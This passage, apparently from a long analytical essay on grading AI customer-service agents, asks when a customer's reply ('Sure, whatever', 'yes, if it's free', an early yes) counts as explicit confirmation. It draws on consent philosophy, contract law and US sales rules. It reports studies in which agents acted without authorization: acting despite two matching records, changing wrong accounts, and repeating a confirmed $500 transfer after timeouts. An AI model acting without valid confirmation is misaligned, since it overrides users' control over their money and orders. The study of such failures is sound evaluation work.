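| "Yes" | The swap on the stated terms | It answers the only question the agent asked. |
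| "Yep do it" | The swap on the stated terms | It answers the question and tells the agent to act. |
| "Ok" | The swap on the stated terms | It follows a yes/no question. After a statement, it might only acknowledge. |
| "Uh-huh" | Probably the swap | It is in the right place for an answer, but people often use it just to let someone continue. |
| "Thanks" | Nothing for certain | The customer may be thanking the agent for the information. |
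| "How long will it take?" | Nothing yet | It puts off the decision. |
| "Ok", after the agent has answered "two days" | Nothing for certain | It may only acknowledge the delivery time. |
| "The quiet one, yes" | The choice of keyboard, and perhaps the swap | It reads like an answer to "which one?", which the agent didn't ask. |
| "$20 more and no changes after that" | Nothing | It shows that the customer read the terms. |
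| "That works for me" | The swap on the stated terms | It agrees in words, without a "yes". |
| "I need it by Friday" | Nothing for certain | The customer may be agreeing, setting a condition or objecting. |
| "No problem, go ahead" | The swap on the stated terms | The "no" belongs to "no problem". |
| "Yes", if the agent had also asked "Is that every item you want to change?" | At least one of the two things | The customer may have answered only the last question. |

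Counting "ok" as acceptance is open to challenge, because Walker lists "okay" among the words that only implicate acceptance. However, the caller in her example says "okay" while the host is still giving advice, whereas "Shall I proceed?" asks for a decision. A customer who answers that question with "ok" but doesn't want the swap has misled the agent, while someone who says "ok" to a piece of information without accepting it hasn't misled anyone.

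An agent could easily do what the last row describes by accident. The retail policy requires the reminder about naming every item, and the agent may well phrase it as a question in the same message as the proposal. Asking the two questions in separate messages would remove the doubt.

"The quiet one, yes" is the hardest reply to classify. I would not treat it as explicit confirmation of a $20 charge if the agent had discussed several keyboards, because the customer may still be choosing among them.

 

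### Why the word "yes" is not enough

A checker that searches for the literal word "yes" misses some confirmations and accepts some replies that don't confirm anything. The search is instant and avoids these judgements, and the retail policy does include "(yes)" in brackets.

Checking only for the word "yes" produces false acceptances when a customer writes it without giving permission. A customer who writes "Yes, I saw the price. Is there a cheaper one?" is putting off the decision. A customer may also write "Yes?" in reply to being greeted by name, or answer "yes" to only the second of two questions. The same check produces false rejections when a customer agrees in other words, such as "please do", "go ahead" or "that works for me". It would then report a violation even though the agent had followed the rule.

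The number of real acceptances the search misses depends on how the agent asks. In Krahmer and colleagues' study, callers nearly always said "yes" or an equivalent when an explicit question was correct, far more often than the film characters did. An agent can get more "yes" replies by asking for that word, as the agent in the speaker log did. Even then, a customer who types "go ahead" has agreed, and a "yes" followed by a question still needs to be read in full.

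Adding words like "ok", "sure" and "right" to the search makes the checker miss fewer real acceptances, but it also produces more false matches, because people use the same words to show that they are listening. Looking at the agent's previous message helps more. An "ok" after a single yes/no question about a proposed swap is much better evidence of acceptance than a "yes" after a statement of the price.

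## Indifferent, hedged and conditional agreement

Some replies answer the agent's question without clearly agreeing. In entry 4 of the keyboard log, the customer writes "Sure, whatever" straight after "Shall I proceed?", so the reply is hard to read as a mere acknowledgement, but "whatever" makes the agreement doubtful. Customers also write "I guess", "fine, if you must", "yes, if it's free" and "yes, but use my other card". Some of these replies only express how the customer feels, while others ask the agent to do something different, so they are not all weak agreement.

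### What the extra words change

"Whatever" suggests indifference. The customer asked for the quiet keyboard in entry 1 and presumably still wants it, so they are probably indifferent to the $20, the warning, or being asked at all. They can accept the terms without caring about them.

"Fine, if you must" suggests reluctance, but people often permit things they would rather avoid. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, mentions a host who lets someone he dislikes come to his party. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, notes that we are often relieved when someone doesn't use the permission we gave them. A customer who agrees to pay a surcharge has still agreed, even if they resent it.

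Uncertainty is more serious, because a customer who is still deciding hasn't accepted anything yet. "I guess" can mean this, or it can be a grumpy yes. It helps to look at what the customer is unsure about. "Yes, I think that's the right order" expresses doubt about a fact the agent can look up. "I guess, unless I'm better off keeping the old one?" leaves the decision open. A vague reply can even be a polite refusal. *"Next Time" Means "No"* (Clausen, 2020) studies how people turn down sex without using the word "no", and customers decline upgrades in much the same way.

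A condition or an amendment changes what the customer accepts. If an agent offers a swap for $20, "Yes, but use my other card" accepts the swap with a different payment method, and "yes, if it's free" accepts it only at no charge. Enthusiasm doesn't remove the condition, so "Absolutely, as long as it's free!" doesn't permit the $20 charge. An indifferent "Sure, whatever" probably does.

The word "if" is an unreliable sign of a condition. A customer who says "Fine, if you must" is usually just complaining. But if the agent had said it could make the change only by cancelling the whole order, the customer might mean the "if" literally. In that case, an agent that knew of another way would not have permission to cancel.

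### What consent is

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, an act of communication, or both. They mostly discuss sex and surgery, where mistakes do far more harm than choosing the wrong keyboard, but they also discuss everyday permissions such as borrowing a mug.

On the state-of-mind view, people consent by making a decision, whether or not they express it. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, takes this view but adds that a decision made under duress, for example, may lack moral force. Defenders of the view appeal to autonomy, arguing that if consent lets people control what others may do to them and their property, their own choice should be enough. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, describes the choice as waiving one's objection to an act, and treats words as evidence of that choice. Hurd's version is more demanding because the person must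 intend that the other person act.

Nobody else can observe the decision. Bolinger imagines Arnold, who asks a surgeon called Beth for an operation he doesn't strictly need. He could sign a form and say he understands the risks without having made the required decision. Beth therefore can't be sure she has permission, and if she is conscientious, she may refuse to operate. Defenders of the view that consent requires this decision reply that she would be blameless if she relied on his words. Bolinger objects that Beth wants to avoid wronging Arnold, and she could be blameless and still wrong him.

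Tom Dougherty argued in *Yes Means Yes: Consent as Communication* (2015) that a private decision isn't enough for consent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) reconstructs the argument as an analogy with promising. A promise creates a duty, and consent removes one. Promises are of little use unless both people know who owes what, so they need to be communicated, and consent probably does too. Suppose Paula lets Tim use her car while she is away, and Tim promises to water her plants. It would be odd if he had to tell her about his promise but she could give her permission silently. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, sets out a related point about accountability. If someone acts without consent, the other person can confront them and expect amends only if both believe there was no consent and each believes the other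 believes it.

Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept this account of promises but reject it for consent. The hardest cases for Dougherty involve people who are willing but haven't shown it. In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, Dougherty (2019) discusses Kimberly Ferzan's example of Jane, who would be happy to let Jim use her pool, though he doesn't know this. If he swims without asking, he is disrespectful, yet it seems odd to treat him like someone who swims after she has refused. Dougherty replies that acting without any sign of consent can be wrong and still be far less bad than acting against someone's will.

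Dougherty also thinks that consent must be intentional, so his account requires both a decision and some public expression of it. When the stakes are high, that expression has to be communication. Bolinger argues that such accounts bring back Beth's problem, because Beth still can't observe the decision. On Bolinger's own account, communicating consent is enough to give permission, even if the speaker privately doesn't mean it.

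This allows people to consent by accident, which many will find hard to accept. Bolinger therefore adds two constraints. Members of the community must generally know that the words or gesture give permission, and people must be able to avoid them without much hardship. The permission also fails if the other person has good evidence that the speaker didn't mean it. When a newcomer raises her hand at an auction, the auctioneer may record a bid unless he can tell that she doesn't know what the gesture means.

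### How the views apply to "sure, whatever"

Alexander holds that the customer consents if they have waived their objection to the swap and the charge. An indifferent customer can do that, and "sure" is decent evidence that this one did. Hurd holds that the customer must intend the agent to make the swap, and entry 1 suggests that they do. On either view, a reader can't establish consent from the log alone, because the words are only evidence of it.

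Bolinger holds that the words themselves give permission. Most people know what "sure" means after a yes/no question, and a customer who doesn't want the swap can type "no" just as easily. In the reply "sure, whatever", the "whatever" doesn't cancel the "sure". On Dougherty's view, the log records the communication but isn't proof of the decision behind it.

The three views differ if the customer later says, "I never agreed, I was just trying to get rid of you." On Bolinger's account, the agent had permission to make the swap it proposed, while on the other two it lacked permission but wasn't to blame. A grader would reach the same verdict under all three, because the agent had no way to detect that the customer didn't mean to agree.

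The dispute matters more when a customer is willing but says nothing. A simulated customer's hidden instructions might state that the customer will pay up to $30 extra. A researcher who reads them may want to excuse an agent that charged $20 without asking. The state-of-mind view gives some support for this, but the retail policy doesn't, because the agent never obtained explicit confirmation.

In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty (2018) proposes a duty to take adequate steps, before acting, to find out whether the other person is willing. People on both sides of the dispute could accept this duty. A confirmation rule is similar because it also governs what the agent does before acting. In a later paper, Dougherty raises the possibility that local conventions determine how people consent to the use of their property, even if they don't determine sexual consent. Charging a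 customer's card would count as using their property, and an operator's policy is one place where such a convention can be written down, so a grader has good reason to begin with the policy's wording.

### Three standards a grader could adopt

The most lenient standard counts any acceptance in words, even "Sure, whatever". Contract law offers some support for it. According to Classcaster's *Contract Formation*, courts used to speak of "a meeting of the minds", but in more modern decisions they look at the outward signs of agreement. The standard also suits text chat, where the agent can't reliably measure enthusiasm.

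Suppose an airline agent asks whether to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The customer says no twice, then answers the third request with "Fine, if you must." This reply accepts the proposal, but the agent may simply have worn the customer down. Bolinger argues that words no longer communicate consent when the person seeking it has made refusing too burdensome. Asking two extra times is mild pressure, but a grader who reads only the last reply will miss it.

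A stricter grader could accept only an unhedged yes and reject "Sure, whatever". This follows the plain meaning of "explicit", and asking the user again usually takes little effort. Many American universities apply a similar standard to sexual consent. Yale's policy, which Dougherty quotes in his paper on due diligence, requires "positive, unambiguous, and voluntary agreement", although it doesn't require the word "yes".

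The same grader would also have to reject the confirmation of a customer who writes, after a death in the family, "I guess there's no point going now. Yes, cancel it." The "I guess" expresses sadness, and the instruction is clear. Asking this customer to confirm again would be unkind and wouldn't make the agent any more certain. The standard works better if it rejects only hedges that leave the decision open, but then it differs little from the lenient standard.

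A grader could also demand clearer agreement when an action is costly or hard to reverse. Bolinger makes a good case that one shouldn't rely on a weaker signal of consent when a much stronger one is easy to get and a mistake would be serious and fall mostly on the person consenting. "Sure, whatever" might be enough for an agent to change a default address, but not to cancel a $2,000 trip.

This standard is hard to apply in cases like the keyboard swap. One grader could call the swap low stakes because it costs only $20, and another could call it high stakes because it is final. The retail policy doesn't set a threshold, and its revised version requires the same explicit yes for small updates as for large ones. A grader who invents a higher standard for expensive orders will fail agents for breaking a rule they never received. The standard makes more sense for an operator, who can write the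 threshold into the policy in advance.

The lenient standard fits the current retail policy best, provided that the grader checks earlier messages for pressure on the user and doesn't treat replies that leave the decision open as confirmation. Under this standard, "Sure, whatever" counts as accepting the proposal in entry 3. "I guess" on its own is borderline, and the agent should have asked again.

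### When a second question is worth asking

A second question costs the customer time and may annoy them, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify that. Let *p* be the probability that the customer doesn't want the action despite their reply, *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, *r* the chance that another question would reveal the mistake, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

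r × p × L > c

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a second question costs the equivalent of $0.50 and reveals 80% of mistakes, and that 2% of customers who write "sure, whatever" don't want the action.

| Reply | Chance of a mistake | Possible loss | Expected loss prevented | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, whatever" | 2% | $20 | $0.32 | No |
| "Sure, whatever" | 2% | $600 | $9.60 | Yes |
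| "I guess" | 15% | $20 | $2.40 | Yes |

If the agent can reverse a mistaken action, the only loss is whatever it takes to undo it, so a second question matters more before a cancellation than before an address change.

The wording of the question affects *r*. A customer who answered "sure, whatever" to "Shall I proceed?" will probably answer similarly if the agent repeats it. If the agent instead asks "Would you rather pay the $20 or keep the keyboard you have?", the customer has to choose. After "I guess", the agent could ask what they are unsure about. Siemens' advice to confirm only once is sensible when the first answer was clear, but a doubtful answer is a reason to ask again.

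If a user accepts a proposal to cancel a $600 ticket by saying "sure, whatever", the agent has obtained the confirmation that the policy requires. A more careful agent would have checked again before canceling, so a grader can record the missing check as poor service, but not as a violation of the confirmation rule.

### Amendments

Contract law has long had rules for a yes that changes the terms. Williams (1931), in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute*, defines acceptance as "an expression of assent to the terms" of the offer. A reply that alters those terms is usually a counter-offer, which rejects the original offer and makes a new one. The international sales rule in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* makes an exception for changes that aren't material, which become part of the contract unless the person who made the offer promptly objects. Trans-Lex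 lists the price, other monetary obligations and the goods among the material terms.

The analogy with counter-offers is imperfect. The shop receives $20 whichever card the customer uses, so it may not care about the change, but the customer's permission depends on which card is charged. Counter-offer rules also protect the person who made the offer from terms they never proposed, while a confirmation rule protects the customer, who in this case wrote the new term.

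If the customer has only one other card on file, "yes, but use my other card" identifies that card and gives the agent permission to charge it. A strict reader of the policy could object that the agent never listed that card before the customer said yes. The agent can avoid this objection by restating the change and asking once more. If the customer has two other cards on file, the agent has to ask which one to use.

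If a customer writes "yes, but use my gift card", charging the original card would be a clear violation. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, similarly explain some cases of deception as valid consent to something other than what happened. If the gift card balance is too low, the agent still has no permission to charge the original card or any other payment method.

### "Yes, if it's free"

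Chadha, in *Conditional Consent*, distinguishes two ways to attach a condition to consent. A person can limit what their consent covers, or consent only if the condition is met. "Yes, but use my other card" is most naturally read as a limit on what the yes covers. "Yes, if it's free" could be either, but both readings permit a free swap and not one that costs $20.

In the keyboard log, the agent has already said the swap costs $20. If the customer then replied "Yes, if it's free", the condition would be false. They may have missed the price or be trying to negotiate, but either way they would have turned down the $20 swap. The agent should say so plainly and ask what they want to do.

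Suppose instead that the agent had asked only, "Shall I swap it for the quiet one?" The customer's condition now depends on a fact they may not know. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, separates an acceptance that adds a new term from one that adopts the offer's terms but takes effect only if something happens. "Yes, if it's free" resembles the second kind when the price might really be zero. (Whether the agent should have stated the price before asking is a separate matter.)

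The condition holds if the quiet keyboard costs no more than the old one when the agent makes the change. The agent has to check this because it can look up both prices and the customer can't. A reader of the log should look for that check before the write action.

| What the log contains | Did the condition hold? | Did the customer confirm the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up both prices, finds them equal, and makes the swap. | Yes | Yes, and the log shows the check. |
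| The agent makes the swap without looking, and the prices turn out to be equal. | Yes | Arguably, but the agent was guessing. |
| The agent finds a $20 difference and makes the swap anyway. | No | No |
| The agent finds a $20 difference, tells the customer, receives "ok, go ahead", and makes the swap. | No | Yes, through the later reply. |

The lucky guess in the second row is the difficult case. Hurd's distinction between doing wrong and being to blame helps here. The customer received the swap they had agreed to, but the agent had no grounds for believing it had permission. If the grader can record only one verdict, it should be a failure, because the agent would have done the same had the keyboard cost $20 more. An earlier price lookup, even one made before the customer's reply, would be enough to avoid this verdict if the prices were still current.

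Some conditions depend on facts that only the customer can find out, as in "yes, if it fits on my desk" or "yes, if my manager is happy with it", so the agent has to wait for the customer's answer. "Yes, if it arrives by Friday" is harder, since the agent can look up an estimated delivery date but can't know that the parcel will arrive on time. It should give the customer the estimate and ask whether that is good enough.

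## A yes given before the details were stated

In entry 1 of the keyboard log, the customer writes, "Swap the keyboard in my order for the quiet one. Yes, go ahead." If a grader rejected "Sure, whatever" in entry 4, the only other possible confirmation would be this earlier yes, which the customer gave before the agent stated any terms.

In entry 1, the customer makes a request by telling the agent what they want, whereas a confirmation is a reply to the agent's account of what it is about to do. The "yes" doesn't answer any question. The customer may have added it for emphasis, or because they expected the agent to ask and wanted to save time.

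### The argument against counting it

The case against treating entry 1 as confirmation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent is always to something in particular.
2. The price, the payment method and the bar on later changes are part of what the customer has to approve.
3. Nobody had settled these when the customer wrote entry 1.
4. So entry 1 does not approve the change that the agent made in entry 5.

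Few people would reject the first premise outright. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets someone into her home has not let anyone else in, and has not agreed to a kiss. But people can consent to things they can describe only roughly. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty imagines that Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, who agrees without knowing what the surprise will be. Arguably, Cameron still has a rough class of actions in mind. If the surprise were a punch, Cameron could fairly complain of not having agreed to it. In another of Dougherty's cases, a patient wrongly expects the doctor to photograph their stomach instead of taking a biopsy, but their consent covers the biopsy because they said that either was fine.

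So consent can cover a whole class of actions, and the keyboard customer's early yes may have covered some swaps. They didn't mention money, so they probably had in mind a swap at about the same price. Perhaps $20 more is close enough and $200 isn't. The agent could have asked the customer where the limit was, which a reader of the log can only guess.

Dougherty describes three views of valid consent in medical ethics that help answer a possible objection to the second premise, that the customer approved a swap and the price is only a circumstance of it. On the first view, patients must understand a procedure's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, wherever they learned about them. On the second, the doctor must also have disclosed all of this. On the third, patients need only a basic grasp of the procedure, but the doctor must still take reasonable steps to disclose the rest. If the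 keyboard customer didn't already know the price, entry 1 fails on all three views, because the customer didn't understand the terms and the agent hadn't disclosed them.

Dougherty's own account depends on who is responsible for the ignorance. If someone has a duty to help you decide, and you decide as you do because they failed in that duty, they can't use your decision to justify what they did. A doctor who never mentions that an operation causes sterility can't rely on the signature of a patient who was unwilling to become sterile. When the customer wrote entry 1, the agent hadn't failed in any duty, because it hadn't yet had a chance to speak. But if it had gone straight from the lookup to the write action, its silence would explain why the customer didn't object to the price. The duty covers only what the agent can reasonably be expected to know, which includes a price it can look up.

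This account also explains why entry 4 is better evidence than entry 1. According to Dougherty, people who choose not to take in a proper disclosure are responsible for some of their own ignorance. A customer who types "Sure, whatever" without reading the terms is responsible in this way, but in entry 1 the customer had no terms to read.

The third premise fails when customers settle the details themselves. One might write, "Swap it for the quiet one, anything under $50 is fine." In Chadha's terms, this limits the scope of the consent, which covers a charge of $20 but not one of $60. The message doesn't settle which card the agent may charge or show that the customer knows the order will be final. A more thorough customer could cover those points too by writing, "Put up to $50 on my Visa, and I know I can't change or cancel it afterward." That customer has given real permission for a $20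 swap, and the agent needs to ask again only because the policy requires it. The customer in entry 1 didn't settle the details this way, so the argument against that yes holds.

### What the customer didn't know

How much an early yes counts depends on what was missing when the customer gave it. A tool call needs certain values, called *arguments*, such as an order number or a payment method. The customer may have supplied all of them, left one out, or supplied them all without knowing what the action would cost. The agent may also have given the customer a wrong detail.

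| What the customer knew | Example | What the yes covers |
|---|---|---|
| Every argument | "Cancel order 4417, I bought it by mistake. Yes, I'm sure." | The cancellation, unless it has a consequence they don't know about |
| All but one argument | The keyboard request, from a customer with a credit card and a gift card | A swap, but no particular payment method |
| Every argument, but not a consequence | A request that names the payment method, before a lookup shows a $20 difference | A swap at about the same price |
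| A wrong detail | The agent says $12, the customer says yes, and the real difference is $20 | A $12 swap |

Entry 1 lacks both an argument and a consequence. The consequence, a bar on later changes, comes from the policy rather than a lookup, but the customer is just as unlikely to know about it.

A wrong detail is easy to miss in a log because the proposal, the question, the yes and the tool call all come in the right order. To catch it, a reader has to compare what the agent said with what its tools returned. If the agent notices the mistake before acting, it should correct the price and ask again. If the real price is lower than the quoted one, few customers would object, and it seems fair to treat the yes as covering it.

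The customer can also be wrong. Someone who writes "Delete the folder, it's empty" may have forgotten a file in it. They have named the folder and the action, but their reason for deleting it is false, and perhaps only the agent can see that.

### The look-or-ask standard

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act on such a request. The standard draws on the linguistic idea of *presupposition*, meaning what a speaker takes for granted. For example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits.

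They treat a claim φ as the set of situations in which it is true, and the agent's evidence σ as the set of situations that could have produced what it has seen. If a search reports two matches, every situation in σ contains two matching reservations, so the evidence refutes the claim that there is only one. An action *a* on an instruction *u* is *licensed* if and only if

for every φ in Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q_a ∩ V_a, or φ ∈ D_a

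Π(u) contains every claim that the action relies on, whether the user stated it or took it for granted. Each claim has to pass by one of these routes:

- It is *settled* (σ ⊆ φ) if the agent has seen that it is true, for example because a complete list contains one match.
- It is *resolved* if the agent presented it to the user as an open matter (Q_a), and the user then decided it in favor of the action or explicitly authorized the action as it stood (V_a).
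- It is *disclosed* (D_a) if the agent told the user about it while the action could still be undone. An agent could cancel one reservation and then mention the other.

For support, Zhao and colleagues cite the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a 1958 summary of US law on people who act for others. It says that an agent is ordinarily not authorized to act if the agent should realize that an instruction could have conflicting interpretations. This supports asking about an ambiguous request, but it doesn't show that an agent must check a clear one.

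The researchers tested 36 earlier language models on 16 such requests, with 80 runs per model under each condition. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest Claude and GPT models they could use. Each model had tools to search, open records and take an irreversible action. When two records matched, the standard required the model to ask. The table shows how often the models acted without asking.

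| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both | 20% | 0% |

When the earlier models were given only a count, they acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened the second record and in 74% of the runs in which they had not. The models chose whether to open it, so part of this difference may reflect how cautious they already were. These rates also depend on a one-sentence prompt that described only the agent's role. Adding an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorized cut the 54% to 9%, but it also made many models hesitate when only one record matched.

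If an agent's tools return the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, however cautious it is. Zhao and colleagues prove that any such agent is equally likely to act before its first question in both cases. To tell them apart, the agent has to ask the user, or the operator has to provide a better tool.

A second experiment tested how models respond when users make a false claim, such as that a folder is empty. The 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true acted in 28% of runs despite a count showing it was false. That share was 67% when the user made no claim, so making one seems to have prompted the models to check it. But when users said there was only one matching reservation and the search counted two, 18 reliable models acted more often, in 78% of runs instead of 65%. A user's confidence about the details doesn't replace a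 lookup, and the same presumably applies to a confident "yes, go ahead", which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

They also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of τ-bench's retail tasks. When the lookup returned the added customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, even though their instructions included the confirmation rule. A revised lookup that required a street address before returning either account prevented every such error. With a simulated user who knew the address, the models completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name.

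Asking the user doesn't help if the answer can't settle the question. Two of the newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. According to a language model that reviewed these conversations, ten followed a reply that fitted both accounts. The other four came after the agent called an account verified and the user told it to continue, so those users approved an action based on a wrong detail.

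### Where the standard and the retail policy disagree

Suppose a customer gives an order number and a valid reason for cancelling, and a lookup shows that the order is still pending. The look-or-ask standard lets the agent cancel immediately because every claim behind the request is settled, but the retail policy requires it to list the details and get a yes first. Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of requests when the information available to it showed exactly one matching record. Zhao and colleagues count its questions in such cases as unnecessary, but the retail policy would require an agent to ask them.

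The standard also lets an agent act first and explain afterward if the user can still undo the action. The policy forbids this too, and results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that it should. They gave 13 earlier models a way to reverse their actions. Twelve of them acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of those told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The exception wouldn't cover the keyboard agent anyway, because the swap can't be undone.

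The policy is sometimes more lenient than the look-or-ask standard. An agent that lists the details and gets a yes has followed the policy's wording, even if it never mentions that two accounts match the customer's name. Under the look-or-ask standard, it would still be unsettled whether this is the right account.

They differ because the standard tests whether the agent's assumptions are true, while the policy also gives the customer the final decision. This matters most for costs. It's unclear whether "swap it for the quiet one" assumes that the swap is free. If it does, the $20 difference makes that assumption false, and the agent has to tell the customer. Otherwise, the standard doesn't cover the $20, and the agent could charge it without telling the customer. Zhao and colleagues tested only claims about which record a user meant and whether a record was empty, so their results don't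 settle this. The standard therefore works well for missing or ambiguous arguments but poorly for unexpected costs.

### What a recorded yes must show in US telephone sales

In the US, eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2010, text current to July 2026) requires telephone sellers to disclose certain information before a customer consents to pay, including the total cost, the quantity, any material restrictions, and any policy of refusing refunds or cancellations. "Material" means likely to affect the customer's choice. *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, a business guide from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, adds that sellers must disclose this information before they ask for a card number. A telephone seller who relied on a yes given before the price was disclosed would break the Rule.

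For some payment methods, the seller also needs authorization it can verify later. An audio recording qualifies only if it clearly shows that the customer authorized the payment and had received the information in the table.

| Information the customer must receive | What the keyboard log contains |
|---|---|
| An accurate description of the goods | "The quiet one" in entry 1 and "it" in entry 3 |
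| The number of charges, if more than one | Only one charge |
| The date of the charge | Not stated |
| The amount | $20 |
| The customer's name | Not stated |
| The account, identified clearly enough for the customer to know which one will pay | "Your card" |
| A telephone number for questions | Not stated |
| The date of the authorization | Not stated |

The Rule is only an analogy, because it covers telephone sales, not typed chats. This list also doesn't apply to credit and debit cards that other federal laws protect. But for every charge, the seller needs the customer's "express informed consent" to the charge and the use of an identified account. A seller that already has the customer's payment details must say which account it will charge and get express agreement to use it. "Your card" would probably be clear enough only for a customer with one card.

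The Rule is stricter when a seller with stored payment details offers a free trial that turns into a paid service. The customer must then provide at least the last four digits of the account number, and the seller must record the whole transaction. Reading out four digits takes more attention than saying "yes", so it is better evidence that the customer knew which account would be charged.

Sellers must also keep a copy of the consent request as they presented it, along with the consent itself. In a log, the agent's proposal serves as that copy.

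### What the agent has to state

Most of these eight items would be clutter in a chat about a keyboard. A shop's agent doesn't need to tell customers their own names, and the log normally records the date. But before asking for a yes, the agent should at least state:

- the order or booking and what will happen to it;
- the total that the customer will pay or get back;
- the account involved, if money will move;
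- any other consequence likely to affect the customer's decision, especially if the action is final.

The agent should take particular care with any value it chose itself, because the customer may have no other way to learn it. If the agent can't know the exact price, it can give a maximum and ask the customer to approve that. The FTC similarly lets sellers of some subscription plans give a range of costs for later purchases.

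In entry 3 of the keyboard log, the agent comes close to this minimum. It gives the price and asks a direct question, but "your card" may be ambiguous. It also warns that the order "cannot be changed again" without mentioning that the customer can't cancel it, which could easily matter to someone unsure about the new keyboard. A better message would be, "I'll swap your keyboard for the quiet one and charge the extra $20 to your Visa ending in 5521. You won't be able to change or cancel the order afterward. Shall I proceed?"

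There is a good case for leaving out what the customer already knows. Long lists hide important details, and the FTC warns sellers not to bury disclosures in unrelated information. A seller that offers a second product during the same call doesn't have to identify itself again if its identity hasn't changed. Some philosophers Dougherty discusses also think it doesn't matter where a person's understanding comes from, so a patient who is a medical expert may not need the doctor's explanation.

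Repeating a detail can reveal a mistake. A customer who asked for "the quiet one" may discover from the summary that the agent chose the wrong model. The retail policy also makes no exception for details the customer already knows, so an agent that follows it should name even those the customer supplied, though it can do so briefly.

A grader can reasonably excuse a missing detail if the log shows that the customer knew it, either because they wrote it or because the agent had already told them and it was still correct. A grader can't assume from the log that the customer saw the price on the shop's website. Even if the customer knew every detail, the agent had to ask before acting.

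## Which action a yes refers to and how long it lasts

*Binding* is the link between a yes and the particular action it approves, including that action's arguments. To check it, a reader finds the proposal the customer accepted and compares it with the tool call, value by value.

In the keyboard log, the order and the new keyboard match the agent's proposal, but the payment method doesn't. The agent proposed to charge "your card" in entry 3 and charged a gift card in entry 5, so even a grader who accepts "Sure, whatever" as a yes should conclude that the customer did not confirm this call. The mismatch might be excusable if the lookup in entry 2 showed only a gift card on file, because "your card" could then hardly have meant anything else.

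European payment law shows how a rule can miss such a mismatch. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires a payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to authenticate the payment with a code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The keyboard charge changed neither, so it would pass a test of amount and payee alone.

*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, has a mode in which software does the comparison. The software links the customer's confirmation to a hash of the draft (a short fingerprint computed from its content) and submits the draft only if certain fields match the confirmed values. Someone has to choose these fields carefully for each task. For the retail tools, it is safest to check every argument in the call.

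### One yes and several proposals

Suppose the agent lists three actions (swapping a keyboard, returning a mouse and changing an address), gives the details of each, and asks, "Shall I do all three?" A yes covers all of them. The retail policy doesn't require a separate reply for each action, and asking three times would add little.

The yes covers only the actions on the list, though. If the shop can't take the mouse back, the agent needs a new yes to exchange it instead. The agent should also check whether the customer still wants the keyboard, since they may have been counting on the refund to pay for it. European payment law similarly ties one approval of a batch to the total amount and the named payees. In a question to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, the industry worried about batch files with thousands of account numbers. Customers are unlikely to read a list that long, so a yes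 to it would specify the actions precisely but would be weak evidence that the customer knew what was on the list.

An agent can also split the list. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer-service task in which the agent asked the customer to confirm several blocks of returns and modifications separately. This makes the conversation longer, but the customer can refuse one block without explaining which parts of a long message they accept.

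When the agent makes several proposals in turn, a "yes" applies to the latest one. For example, the agent offers to cancel the order, the customer asks what else is possible, the agent offers to swap the keyboard, and the customer says "yes". The customer is answering the latest question, so the "yes" approves the swap and not the cancellation. If the agent had instead asked, "Shall I cancel the order or swap the keyboard?", a bare "yes" would approve neither.

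### Retries after an error

Unless the customer has agreed to more, a yes covers one execution. If a tool returns an error and nothing has changed, the agent can repeat the identical call, because the customer hasn't yet received what they approved. But if a charge to a credit card fails, the agent needs a new yes before trying the gift card.

Timeouts are harder because they leave it unclear whether the action happened. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose user has confirmed one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent repeats the transfer and moves another $500. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement,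 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Many systems issue a token for each approved action and refuse to accept the same token twice. This doesn't prevent repeated actions if the agent can get a new token for the same confirmation. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the token system issued a new one every time. Their alternative, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each confirmation, the action it approved and the number of uses left. A genuine retry carries the same key as the first attempt, so a service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of acting again. CapLease produced no duplicate actions in their tests, but neither did an ordinary server ledger that stored the same records. Both methods depend on the outside service recognising the key.

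The software also has to recognise when two differently written calls would have the same effect. In a test on 648 pairs of calls, 13.9% of equivalent calls went undetected. Xu and colleagues cut this to 0.9% by adding rules for each tool.

A log may not include such keys. After a timeout, the reader should check the log for a lookup that showed whether the first attempt had worked. If both attempts went through, the customer confirmed only one of them, even though every argument in the second matches the proposal.

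### Changes between the yes and the call

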